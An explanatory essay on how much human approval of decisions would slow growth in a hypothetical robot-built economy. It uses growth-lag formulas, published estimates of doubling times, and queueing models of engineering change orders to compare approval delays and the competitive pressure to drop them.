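# Human approval in a robot-built economy: how much it slows growth, and whether competition removes it

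## The robot-built economy and the four decisions people would approve

In a robot-built economy, machines would do nearly all the work of production, including making more machines. Robots would mine and smelt ore, cut parts, assemble more robots and build the factories, while AI systems handled planning, engineering and purchasing. No such economy exists. Researchers study the possibility because it would remove a limit that has always held back physical production, the number of people available to work. People might want to keep some control by approving certain decisions, such as where the factories go and who gets what they make, but each approval would take up a person's time in an economy that otherwise runs without it. How much output is lost to that delay depends on how fast the economy would otherwise grow.

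### Why growth would compound

Adding machines to an ordinary factory raises output only as long as there are people to run them. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, attributes today's slow growth to this shortage of workers. He writes that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

Factories can produce robots, so new capacity comes with its own workforce, and its output can go into further capacity. Suppose that factories and robots worth $100 million produce $70 million worth of new factories and robots in a year, after replacing whatever wears out. If all of that is put to work immediately, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 0.7 a year. The doubling time, which is how long the economy takes to double its productive capacity, equals 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided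 by the growth rate. That is about one year here, compared with 23 years for an economy growing at 3 percent a year. Ten doublings multiply capacity roughly a thousandfold.

*Toward deep automation*, an essay on the future of manufacturing, argues that robot-built factories would rely on simple, specialised devices rather than humanlike robots. Take a product that requires 1,000 separate motions. A line of 1,000 simple devices, each making one motion, can do the work of 1,000 general-purpose robots. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and moves ten times as fast, the line produces a thousand times more per dollar. The bottleneck is then designing the devices, which AI would take over. If that is right, a robot-built economy would constantly produce new and altered designs, and someone would have to decide which of them people need to review.

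### Two estimates of the speed

Davidson and Hadshar, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), describe a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect AI to direct human workers first, which might bring a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in physical output. Robots would then replace the workers, and eventually very small machines would do the building. They estimate the first doubling time for the robot stage in two ways.

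One way to estimate how quickly factories could reproduce themselves is to compare the value of their output with the value of their physical capital. In 2022, US manufacturers produced value equal to a little under half of their physical capital, so that capital would need about two years to reproduce itself. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could shorten this by a factor of two to four. They also judge that running factories day and night would outweigh the labour costs that the ratio leaves out, so they estimate a year or less.

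The other method starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, so a robot that works three times the hours at twice the average worker's pace does $240,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years, because robots multiplying that fast would need new factories, and building a factory in weeks costs far more than building one in a year or two. Removing the pay of human engineers and managers from the robot's price might then halve the figure, which again gives about a year. However, they trust this method less, call the whole piece a rough note, and end one appendix with an estimate of "a few years".

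Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as experience makes robots cheaper. Judging by other industries, the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If that took three doublings, and the first three lasted a year each, the doubling time would drop below a week after about six years, when there would be about 260,000 times as many robots. Davidson and Hadshar put the shortest possible doubling time at days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. This is much weaker evidence than the accounts of real factories behind the first-year figure, since animals can reproduce without building industrial plants such as steelworks.

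Binder, a physicist by training who works at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, replaces the single ratio with the whole supply chain. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other; the set for 2017 covers about 400 industries. Companion tables record the machines and buildings each industry holds and how quickly they wear out. From these Binder calculates how fast the economy could grow if it put everything it made into expansion and kept to 2017 production methods. Write x for the list of each industry's output, A for the materials used up per dollar of output, D for the replacement of worn-out equipment and B for the equipment and buildings an industry must hold. The calculation finds the growth rate g at which

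x = Ax + Dx + gBx

so that output exactly covers materials, replacement and expansion in every industry at once. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest such rate.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's longer technical account, puts g at 0.61 a year and the doubling time at 1.1 years if labour is free and plants keep their current hours. Labour would not be quite free, since robots and data centres cost money. At $30,000 per robot body the doubling time rises to 1.2 years, and if robots and computing both cost ten times as much it rises to 2.1. Running plants around the clock would shorten it. After allowing for poorer ores, a costlier energy supply and the lag between committing resources to new capacity and starting production, Binder arrives at a range of nine months to 1.2 years. Binder also did a coarser calculation, with free labour, for 18 rich countries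 including the United States. Doubling times range from 1.0 to 1.8 years, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data Binder considers distorted.

These rates apply to an economy that has already shifted toward making machinery. Machinery makes up about 1 percent of US output today and would make up 17 percent in the fastest-growing version, so Binder expects several years of rebuilding first. Electricity generation alone would need about four years for its first doubling. Consumption would slow growth further, and if people consumed half the output, the economy would double every 20 months.

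Both estimates are near one year per doubling, but their agreement offers limited reassurance because they overlap. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder, among others, with pointing them to their first method, and both calculations compare yearly output with capital using figures from the same US statistical agency. Both also assume that AI can run all the physical work, which is their most disputable assumption. Binder regards forecasts of slow growth as forecasts that full automation will not happen, and the disagreement does seem to be about that. A year per doubling is a reasonable working figure for judging how much approvals slow growth, and days or weeks per doubling is an extreme case.

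### How far off it is

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, estimated how many robots the world made in 2025 and how quickly annual production had been doubling since 2022.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
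| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |

Denain and Rivière put little weight on the growth figure for humanoids as a sign of an explosion, because the base is tiny and most buyers wanted the machines for research or marketing. Robot arms, which do real factory work, show the slowest growth. People still build and staff the factories. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers and another 40,000 to 120,000 people on the production lines. These doubling times therefore measure the growth of an industry that depends on human labor, and Denain and Rivière mostly leave robots that build robots out of their analysis.

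Production has risen quickly since. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that the market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026, and that their use in factories and warehouses was still mainly experimental. Manufacturing accounted for 13 percent of shipments in the first half of the year, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). MERICS, a German institute that studies China, cites an estimate that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people.

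A few plants now use robots to make robots. On September 12, 2026, the Chinese company UBTECH started production at a factory in Liuzhou that can finish a humanoid every ten minutes and more than 10,000 a year, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). At that pace, 10,000 robots take about 1,700 hours, close to one person's working year, and a line that never stopped would make over 50,000 a year. Human staff work beside the machines. The humanoids stack and unstack pallets, load and carry, while final assembly relies on robotic arms, lifting aids and rotating worktables, according to *Robots building robots* in the state-run newspaper Global Times. At the carmaker XPeng, machines carry out more than 80 percent of the core steps on a new humanoid line, by the company's own account in Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production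 by year-end* (2026). XPeng had aimed to start mass production by the end of 2026 but has since moved the target to January 2027, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026).

So robots are making robots at one or two points in the last stage of manufacture. The mines, steelworks, gearbox makers and building sites that these plants rely on still depend on people.

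### What people would sign off

A sign-off is a person's approval that a decision needs before it can take effect. Advice does not count, and neither does a report that a manager reads afterwards. Four decisions matter most for growth: where factories go, what they buy, how designs change and who gets the output. People approve all of these in some form today, whether to catch errors, to get the consent of the people affected, or to make someone answerable for the result.

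A new factory usually needs two approvals. The company's board or senior managers commit the money, and then public authorities decide whether the factory can be built on the site. A local council or zoning board rules on land use, and an environmental regulator often rules on what the factory releases into the air and water. Officials do catch errors, such as a chemical store on a flood plain, but the larger purpose of their review is to obtain consent from the neighbours who will live with the lorries and the noise. Even a perfect forecast of the noise would not replace that consent.

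Managers handle most procurement approvals. A buyer or plant manager can approve purchases up to a spending limit, and larger ones go to a finance director or the board. Public bodies follow the same pattern under stricter rules; in a US federal agency, a contracting officer signs for the government. The approver may catch a mistake, such as an extra zero in an order, but companies mainly require approval so that a named person is responsible for the spending and nobody approves a payment they requested themselves.

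Design changes go through an engineering change order, a formal request to alter a released part, drawing or program. Engineers and managers from design, production and quality review the request to catch errors. For example, a bracket made two millimetres thicker may no longer clear the cable behind it. For most products, only the company has to approve the change. For aircraft and medicines, a public regulator must also approve the more serious changes, and the signature then also establishes who is responsible.

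Nobody approves how the output of a market economy as a whole is divided. Sales managers decide whose order ships first, and prices determine most of the rest. Governments intervene in limited cases, such as when they require a licence to export certain goods or put military orders ahead of civilian ones in wartime. In a robot-built economy, the division of output would matter far more, because the biggest customer for new machines would be the industry that makes them. Somebody, or some program, would have to decide how much output goes into further factories and how much goes to people. The purpose of approval here is to get people's consent to that split, and the split itself determines how fast the economy grows. On Binder's figures, taking half the output for consumption lengthens the doubling time from about 12 months to 20. That slowdown would come from using output for things like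 houses and hospitals, rather than from asking people for approval.

Whether AI could take over an approval depends on the approval's purpose. If it exists to catch errors, a better checking program can in principle replace the person. If it exists to obtain consent, that consent has to come from the people affected, however capable the software is. If it exists to make someone responsible, that has to be someone a court can fine or an employer can dismiss.

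### Delay, capacity and the question

A sign-off can hold up production through delay, which is how long one approval takes, or through limited capacity, which is how many approvals people can give in a given time. A pharmacist who must spend three minutes checking each prescription before the customer leaves creates a delay of three minutes and has a capacity of 20 checks an hour. A second pharmacist doubles the capacity, but each check still takes three minutes. If 25 customers an hour come to a single pharmacist, the line grows by five an hour, and after four hours a new customer waits an hour for the check to begin.

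Both limits would tighten in a robot-built economy. If the economy doubles every year and factories stay the same size, it needs sites for as many new factories in the first year as it had at the start, and for twice as many the next year. The number of people who can approve them does not double. If the doubling time also shrinks, a one-month wait takes up a growing share of it.

The question is therefore whether sign-off slows growth enough to matter and, if it does, whether competing firms and countries would drop it, as Binder's remark that someone would always say yes to the robots implies. Even a slight slowdown could set off that competition, because differences in growth compound. If two firms start with equal capacity, and one doubles it every 12 months while the other takes 13, the slower firm has a little under three-fifths of its rival's capacity after ten years. Whether it could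 tolerate that depends on how much being smaller would hurt it.

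## How an approval delay changes the growth rate

When an economy reinvests what it makes, a machine that starts late delays any machines it builds, and the delay carries on through every later generation. If approval holds up each new factory by a week, the economy therefore loses more than a week of each factory's output. How much more depends on how fast the economy grows and how long new capacity would take to start producing without the approval delay.

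### The growth formula

Let *a* be the net new capacity that an economy makes each year as a share of what it already has. That is also its growth rate if everything starts work at once. In practice there is a lag, *L*, before new capacity starts to produce. The capacity that starts up today came out of the output of *L* years ago, when the economy was smaller. If the economy grows steadily at rate *g*, its size back then was exp(−*gL*) times its size today, where exp is the exponential function. New capacity arrives in proportion to that smaller size, so

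*g* = *a* · exp(−*gL*)

The growth rate *g* appears on both sides of the equation, so it is easiest to solve by trial. With *a* at 0.79 a year and *L* at three months (0.25 years), a first guess of 0.79 for *g* gives 0.65 on the right-hand side. Putting 0.65 back in gives 0.67, and further rounds stay at 0.67. The three-month lag therefore lengthens the doubling time from 10.5 months to 12.4.

The economist Michał Kalecki introduced the model behind this formula in 1935. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025), a survey of mathematical growth models, derives the same equation and interprets its one positive solution as the fastest growth the economy can attain.

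How much an extra delay slows growth depends heavily on *g*. Differentiating the formula shows that a short extra delay of *d* years lowers the growth rate by about *g*²*d*/(1 + *gL*). Because *g* is squared, the same one-week wait lowers the growth rate far more in a fast economy than in a slow one. Today's experience of delay is therefore a poor guide. At an ordinary interest rate of 5 percent a year, a two-year lag adds about 10 percent to the cost of a factory, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. In an economy growing at 0.8 a year, capital that was already at work would multiply nearly fivefold in those two years.

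*The AI Industrial Explosion* points out in its third part that when the lag is long compared with the doubling time, the lag largely sets the growth rate, and making capital more productive helps only a little. *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013) finds that, for new technologies in general, the time needed to install capacity similarly limits growth once it far exceeds the time needed to earn back the investment. Suppose better robots doubled *a* from 0.79 to 1.58. With a three-month lag, the growth rate would rise by 76 percent. If a long approval stretched the lag to two years and three months, it would rise by only 42 percent.

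### A check against 400 industries

Real economies contain many kinds of capital, so a more detailed model is a useful check on the formula. Binder's input-output calculation allows one lag for structures (buildings and other construction) and another for everything else. The table below gives its annual growth rates, assuming that plants run around the clock with realistic stops for maintenance and that robots cost $30,000 each.

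| Equipment lag | No structure lag | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| About 5 weeks | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

With a three-month lag on everything, the table gives 0.66 and the formula gives 0.67. At six months, the figures are 0.58 and 0.59. This close agreement shows that the short formula loses little of what the large model contains, so it is safe to use for comparing delays. It isn't independent evidence, though, because Binder's equations reduce to nearly the same form when every lag is equal.

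Real waits vary, and uneven waits slow growth slightly less than uniform ones with the same average, because the investments that come into use early start compounding early. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) models investment that comes into use gradually, some of it soon and some much later. If the average wait is 1/*a*, which is 18 months in the paper's main example, growth falls to about 62 percent of the rate without delay. A fixed wait of the same length would reduce it to 57 percent. Uneven waits have this advantage only if the investments are separate, because a factory that needs 20 approvals can't open until the last one is granted.

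*Explosive growth from AI automation* concludes that delays of this kind are small enough to ignore beside the other uncertainties. That seems right for the paper's own question, which is whether full automation would bring explosive growth at all. But the conclusion doesn't carry over to competition between two firms or countries. If one grew at two-thirds a year and the other at 62 percent of that rate, the faster one would be almost 13 times as large as the slower one after ten years.

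### Approvals in an economy that doubles every year

Suppose two firms both have *a* = 0.79 and a physical lag of three months. One of them also requires a person to approve every investment, and the resources stand idle until the approval comes. The delay is the whole wait, including time in a queue. If the firms started at the same size, they would compare as follows after ten years. These figures are illustrations calculated from the formula, not published forecasts.

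| Delay added to every investment | Doubling time | Size of the rival without approval after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 months | equal |
| One day | 12.5 months | 1 percent larger |
| One week | 12.6 months | 7.5 percent larger |
| One month | 13.0 months | 35 percent larger |
| Three months | 14.1 months | 2.2 times as large |
| One year | 18.5 months | 8.9 times as large |
| Two years | 23.4 months | 23 times as large |

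An approval that takes a day barely slows growth. After ten years, the firm that needs approvals and a rival that doesn't would differ by 1 percent, which would be too small to notice among differences in management, location and luck. The effect of a one-week approval is still small, with the rival ending the decade ahead by a little under six weeks of growth. The effect becomes hard to dismiss at three months, because a delay that long doubles the total lag. At two years, the firm with approvals would grow about 35-fold in the decade while its rival grew 800-fold. The firm with approvals would still be growing faster than any large economy ever has, so it would lose only relative to its rival.

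Consuming half of all output would slow this economy about as much as a two-year approval would. The doubling time would lengthen to 23.0 months with the consumption and 23.4 months with the approval. But the consumption would give people half of everything the economy makes, while the benefit of a two-year wait has to come from better decisions, or from the consent and accountability that the approval provides.

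The table also shows why it matters that the delay recurs. A long delay before a one-time decision reduces production much less than a moderate delay repeated for every factory. Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. That lead stays at four times for as long as both sides grow at the same rate. A country that debated for two years before allowing robot factories, and then let them expand freely, would therefore stay four times smaller than one that started immediately. A country that took two years over each factory would be 23 times smaller after a decade and would keep falling further behind.

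The table understates the effect of long delays because it compares firms that are both already growing at their steady rates. A firm that suddenly introduced a two-year approval delay would finish the projects already under way and then add nothing for two years. Allowing for that gap, its rival would be about 35 times as large after ten years, not 23. For a three-month delay the figure rises from 2.2 to 2.5, and for a day or a week the change is negligible.

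### Approvals in an economy that doubles every ten days

The fastest doubling times that Davidson and Hadshar consider possible are days or weeks. Suppose an economy doubles every ten days without approvals, and approval is the only source of delay. In 100 days it grows 1,024-fold without approvals, about 660-fold with a one-day delay on every investment, and about 136-fold with a one-week delay.

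If the economy doubles every ten days, a week of delay leaves the rival 7.5 times as large as the delayed economy after 100 days. If it doubles every year, the same delay leaves the rival only 7.5 percent larger after ten years. The rival doubles about ten times in both cases, but a week is 70 percent of the doubling time in the first and 2 percent in the second. How much a delay slows growth depends on this ratio rather than on the number of days. Over ten doublings, a one-day delay therefore puts the ten-day economy further behind its rival than a one-month delay puts the one-year economy.

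This puts a rough limit on how long people could take to approve each investment as growth speeds up. To keep the delay at 2 percent of the doubling time, they would have a week per decision if the economy doubled every year, about 15 hours if it doubled every month, and under five hours if it doubled every ten days. Five hours is enough to read a summary and ask a few questions, but not to visit a site or consult the people who live beside it. Approval delays would also matter well before growth became that fast. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a central estimate of four to eight months per doubling, after allowing for changed production methods. In an economy that doubles every seven months, with the same three-month physical lag, a three-month approval would leave the rival 7.8 times as large after ten years instead of 2.2 times.

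### When an approval adds no lag

Both examples assume that every investment sits idle for the full length of the approval. Many approvals don't hold up investment for that long, and an approval can take months without adding any delay.

An approval adds no delay if it runs alongside other work that takes at least as long. Suppose a regulator needs eight weeks to review a factory's plan for treating waste water, and the treatment equipment takes 12 weeks to arrive. If the review starts the day the firm orders the equipment, it finishes four weeks before the equipment arrives. A 14-week review would delay the factory by only two weeks. But the firm has to order the equipment before it knows the regulator's decision, so it risks paying for equipment it can't use there if the plan is refused.

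A firm can also apply for approval early. In an economy that doubles every year, it can predict fairly well how many sites it will need next year, so it can submit them now and keep a stock of approved sites. It then never has to hold output back while waiting for a decision, because it always has an approved project to put the output into. The drawback is that the plans are a year old by the time anyone builds them, which matters little for a choice of land but more for a machine whose design changes every month.

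Approving a design once and then building many copies spreads the wait even further. Suppose a new factory design needs 5 percent less capital for the same output, and people take three months to approve it. The firm keeps building the old design in the meantime, so getting the improvement three months late leaves it only about 0.7 percent smaller than it would have been. If each copy needed its own three-month approval, the firm's rival would be more than twice its size after a decade. But approving only the design means people don't check each copy in its own location, so this suits a gearbox better than a chemical plant, where much of the risk depends on who lives nearby.

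Some decisions don't hold up any further production. If people take a year to agree on a new concert hall, they go without it for a year, but the steelworks and robot factories keep growing. The same is true of much of what people care about most in their surroundings, such as housing, parks and public buildings. Slow approval harms the people who want these things, but it barely affects how fast the economy doubles.

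How much a wait for approval slows growth also depends on when it happens. Builders commit capital gradually, so in a factory that takes six months to build, the average dollar is tied up for about three months before the factory is finished. Waiting for approval before construction ties up almost no capital, provided the firm has other approved projects to spend on, while waiting for approval to switch on a finished factory leaves the entire plant idle. Moving a one-month inspection from the end of construction to the beginning could therefore remove most of the slowdown it causes, if the inspector can judge from drawings what would otherwise require a visit to the finished plant.

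### Sign-off beside construction, delivery and commissioning

How much an approval delay slows growth depends on how long the physical work takes. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives one to two years for most factories today, and treats about six months as the best current practice for a large one. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. Standard machinery arrives within weeks, but specialised equipment can take over a year. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could put up buildings in three to six months. Since the average dollar is tied up for about half the construction time, the lag that matters for growth would be two to three months.

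Once a plant is built, it has to be commissioned, which means testing and adjusting it until it runs properly. Commissioning takes longest in metal smelting, oil refining, chemicals and chipmaking. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes that AI could cut commissioning times to about a third. Better management can't speed up some processes much. Precast concrete needs about two weeks to cure. The most advanced chips take about 90 days to pass through a factory, and Binder assumes that this could also fall to a third, which would still leave a month.

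He gives each industry its own lags, cut to the fastest times anyone has demonstrated, and removes all regulatory and administrative time. Growth is then 0.68 a year, which is what the formula gives for a uniform lag of just over two and a half months. Three months is therefore a fair starting point for the physical lag. This growth rate is for an economy with no approvals, so the time taken by any sign-off would add to the lag.

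Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, a 2026 podcast interview with Binder, says the economy would still double roughly every year under "heavy regulation". Whether this holds depends on how long the regulation delays investment. In Binder's table, the economy doubles in 14 months with a one-year lag for structures and about five weeks for equipment. With a two-year lag for structures, doubling takes more than 17 months. Growth can therefore be very fast under heavy regulation, but a heavily regulated country could still fall well behind one without such regulation.

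If the physical work takes three months, an approval that takes a day adds about 1 percent to the total, and one that takes a week adds about 8 percent. An approval that takes a year would last four times as long as all the physical work. Approval's share of the total will grow, because machines will shorten the physical work and can't shorten human deliberation in the same way. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by someone who works on reducing defects in chip production, predicts that AI will speed up the planning of a chip plant tenfold and its engineering work a hundredfold or more. Approvals that now run alongside six months of engineering would then overlap with only a day or two of it. A review that adds no time to the project today could become its longest step, even if the review itself takes no longer than it does now.

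Long waits for equipment need separate treatment because many of them are queues. A large power transformer takes about three months to make, but buyers wait years because other orders are ahead of theirs. Binder excludes such backlogs from his lags. A robot-built economy could shorten that queue by building more transformer plants, but it couldn't manufacture more human approvers.

### Where the formula misleads

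The formula assumes that the economy reinvests everything. No society is likely to do that, and approval delays slow growth less when people consume more. If the economy and its rival each consumed half their output, a three-month delay on every investment would leave the rival about 30 percent larger after ten years, rather than 2.2 times as large, and a one-week delay would leave it 2 percent larger. If the rival reinvested everything instead, most of the gap would come from the difference in consumption.

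The formula also treats all capital as one kind, so every approval delays all investment. In Binder's table, when both lags start at three months, lengthening the lag for structures alone to six months lowers growth from 0.66 to 0.63, while lengthening both lowers it to 0.58. An approval that affected only buildings would therefore reduce growth by less than half as much as one that affected all investment. That advantage would disappear if the machines had to sit idle until the building was finished.

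Of the assumptions behind these results, fixed technology is the most likely to understate the effect of a delay. If cheaper robots keep speeding up growth, as Davidson and Hadshar expect, the doubling time falls below a week after about six years. If every investment along the way waited an extra week, and there were no other lags, the slower economy would reach that point about 12 weeks later. By then, a rival without the delay would be doubling in less than a week, so in those 12 weeks it could double more than 12 times, growing by a factor of over 4,000. This is the most speculative of the growth paths, and shortages of land, energy or materials could end it much earlier. If growth did accelerate like that, though, a delay that made almost no difference in the first years could determine which economy was ahead at the end.

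## Design changes: why a ten-minute approval can take weeks

How long a sign-off takes, whether a day or three months, often depends little on how long the approver spends on the case. Most of the time is spent waiting for the next meeting or for other cases to be handled first. Engineering change orders, the requests to alter a released design, are a good example because researchers have worked out step by step where the time goes.

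### Twenty changes a week in a car's climate control

In *Accelerating the Process of Engineering Change Orders* (1999), Loch and Terwiesch studied the development of a new car's heating and air conditioning. Design changes took weeks or months, and in extreme cases over a year, although the steps added up to less than a day's work. To explain the gap, they built a simplified numerical model in which 20 changes arrive at random times during a 40-hour week.

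One of two design engineers works out a solution, and a simulation engineer tests it on a computer. An analyst then checks the effect on cost, the project manager approves or rejects the change, and a purchaser orders the new parts. The project manager is very busy and considers changes only at a weekly meeting, but decides on all the waiting ones there.

The delay at each step depends mostly on utilisation, the share of a person's available time that incoming cases take up. The simulation engineer needs half an hour to load files and set parameters for each new type of problem. Doing that separately for every change would bring utilisation to 105 percent, so the engineer handles similar changes in pairs, which lowers it to 92.5 percent.

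| Step | Work per change | Utilisation | Average time at this step, with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design (two engineers) | 2 hours | 50% | 3 hours |
| Simulation | 1.6 hours, plus set-up | 92.5% | 25 hours |
| Cost analysis | 45 minutes | 37.5% | 1 hour, during the wait for the meeting |
| Project manager's approval | 10 minutes | 8% | 20 hours |
| Purchasing | 45 minutes | 37.5% | 8 hours |

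A design change requires about five hours of work but takes an average of 56 working hours (seven working days). One in ten takes more than 96 working hours, or nearly two and a half weeks.

Simulation is the bottleneck, the step with the highest utilisation. The engineer can keep up in the long run, but has only three spare hours a week, so when several changes arrive together or one is hard, the backlog takes a long time to clear. If the engineer worked up to two hours of overtime in busy weeks and went home early in quiet ones, the average time at this step would fall from 25 hours to 14.

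The project manager has plenty of time for approvals, since 20 of them take only 200 minutes a week. Changes wait an average of 20 hours because they are approved at a weekly meeting, and the average change arrives halfway between two meetings. The meeting also delays purchasing, because the purchaser receives about 20 approved changes at once and needs two days to work through them. A change spends an average of eight hours there, compared with about one if changes came in one by one. The weekly meeting therefore accounts for nearly half of the 56 hours, about as much as the bottleneck.

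Loch and Terwiesch calculated that if one manager did the cost analysis, approved changes on the spot and ordered the parts, that part of the process would take 10 hours instead of 28. With flexible hours and quicker set-up at the simulation step as well, the whole process would average 20 hours and nine changes in ten would finish within a week, even though a person would still approve every change.

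Real changes took longer than the modelled ones partly because one change often leads to another. *Managing the Process of Engineering Change Orders* (Terwiesch and Loch, 1999), a companion study of the same project, describes how a change to the heating unit can require different pumps or valves, which can require changes to the control unit. Almost any change to a part also affects the tools that make it. Some problems stayed open for over a year, and the engineers felt less urgency about them as time passed.

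Both papers describe one car company in the 1990s, when engineers had weaker software, so the hours at each step are out of date. The ratio of work to waiting may apply more widely. Terwiesch and Loch cite an earlier finding that work took up as little as 8.5 percent of the lead time for airframe changes, close to the roughly 9 percent in their own model.

### If AI did the engineering and people kept the meeting

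Suppose AI did the design, simulation, cost analysis and purchasing instantly, but the project manager still approved changes once a week. The average time would fall from 56 working hours to about 20, so the process would be less than three times as fast. For machines that run day and night, the average wait for a ten-minute approval would be 84 hours, or half a calendar week.

The delay would be longer when one change leads to another. Machines would have the follow-up to an approved change ready minutes after the meeting ended, but it would wait a full week for the next meeting. A chain of five changes, each discovered only after the previous one was in place, would take four and a half weeks on average. AI could shorten this by working out the whole chain in simulation and submitting it as one package. That helps only as far as the simulation is accurate, and a large package is harder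 to review than a small one.

Waiting a few days for approval of an improved design hardly slows growth. The wait matters more if the change fixes a fault that has stopped a production line, because the whole line stands idle until the approval meeting.

The simplest remedy is to meet more often. A daily meeting would cut the average wait from 20 working hours to four, and the manager would still spend ten minutes on each change. At 20 changes a week, the delay comes from scheduling, but the manager's time becomes the problem if the number of changes grows.

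### How long cases wait for a busy approver

The simplest formula for a queue applies to one approver who takes cases in the order they arrive:

mean time in the system = 1/(μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of cases the approver could finish in a day without a break between them, and λ is the average number that arrive in a day. The result is in days and includes both the wait and the review. Loch and Terwiesch use a longer formula that allows for batches and set-ups. It reduces to this one when cases arrive one at a time, under their assumption that the time between arrivals and the time per case each have a standard deviation equal to their average.

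A reviewer who needs ten minutes a case and works eight hours can finish 48 cases a day.

| Cases arriving per day | Utilisation | Mean time, including the review |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 11 minutes |
| 24 | 50% | 20 minutes |
| 36 | 75% | 40 minutes |
| 43.2 | 90% | 100 minutes |
| 45.6 | 95% | 200 minutes |
| 47.5 | 99% | 960 minutes (two working days) |
| 48 or more | 100% or more | grows without limit |

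The first row matches the project manager's load of 20 changes a week. If the manager were always free when a change arrived, each change would take 11 minutes instead of 20 hours.

A reviewer who is busy half the time today will have no spare time once the caseload doubles. If cases doubled every year along with the economy, the average time to get an approval would stay under 200 minutes for about 11 months and then rise steeply in the twelfth, so a firm that watched only its waiting times would get little warning. After a second doubling, 96 cases would arrive each day and the reviewer would finish half of them. After a month at that rate, the backlog would contain 20 working days of reviews.

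Better organisation shortens the wait, but each reviewer can still finish at most 48 cases a day. If every case took exactly ten minutes, the average time at 95 percent utilisation, including the wait, would fall from 200 minutes to 105. Alternatively, if two reviewers shared one queue and were each busy 95 percent of the time, the average would be about 103 minutes.

The number of design changes need not double when output does. A firm with ten thousand identical factories has to approve a change to their design only once, so the number of approvals depends on how many different designs there are and how often someone proposes to change them. Cheap AI engineering would probably increase both. The specialised devices that *Toward deep automation* predicts would need many separate designs, and an AI engineer could propose thousands of small savings that no human engineer would have had time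 to look for.

Many of those savings would not be worth a reviewer's time. Terwiesch and Loch give the example of a new rubber compound for a water pipe that saves 50 cents a car on 200,000 cars a year. That might justify $250,000 of new tools, but the change could cause so many unforeseen problems elsewhere that the company would do better to leave the pipe alone. A project manager told them that, as a rule of thumb, he approved changes that paid for themselves within a year, discussed those that took two, and vetoed the rest. The rubber compound would take two and a half years. A program could apply the veto before such a change reached the manager, a simple case of people setting limits in advance.

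### Whether freed workers could do the approving

Economists disagree about a broader version of this problem, in which machines do almost everything and people still have to do the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that the remaining tasks hold growth back. They call these tasks weak links, because production needs all of them and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another. A number σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one task can stand in for another, and they set it at 0.3, which means not very easily. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of costs, and the output of all other tasks stayed the same, total output would multiply by

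(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

If a third of the economy is automated in this way, which is their rough estimate of the share made up of cognitive work, output rises by less than a fifth. If 95 percent is automated, output rises 3.6-fold, and after that it can grow only as fast as people get better at the remaining 5 percent.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation might proceed. If AI continues the historical pattern, income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth explodes before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks, which would include a required human sign-off. As evidence for weak links, they estimate that American business would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth since 1950 if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was that year. The estimate relies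 on asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over by each date, a step they call heroic. It falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1.

Binder argues in reply to this kind of argument that workers can switch tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, he writes, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone who used to do the other 19 could switch to it. He expects machines to be able to do that task too by then.

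The two sides differ less over the model than over whether people move. The 3.6-fold gain assumes that the output of the remaining tasks stays fixed. An equation in Jones and Tonetti's appendix lets workers crowd into those tasks, which changes the exponent to 1/(1−σ) and the gain to 72-fold. Binder's figure of 20 corresponds to the strictest case, where σ is zero and no task can stand in for another at all. In that case output rises 20-fold if everyone moves and doesn't rise at all if nobody does. (These multiples start from an economy in which people do every task, so they aren't forecasts.)

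The project manager's ten minutes are about a thirtieth of the work on each design change. Going by hours alone, if everyone else involved also became an approver, people could handle roughly 30 times as many changes, or five doublings. *The End of Code Review* (2026) reports that developers at large software companies spend 10 to 15 percent of their hours reviewing each other's code. If they did nothing else, they could review seven to ten times as much, or about three doublings. Binder's figure of one task in 20 would allow a little over four. At one doubling a year, retraining everyone would delay the limit by three to five years. At one every ten days, the delay would be less than two months, which is too short to train anyone.

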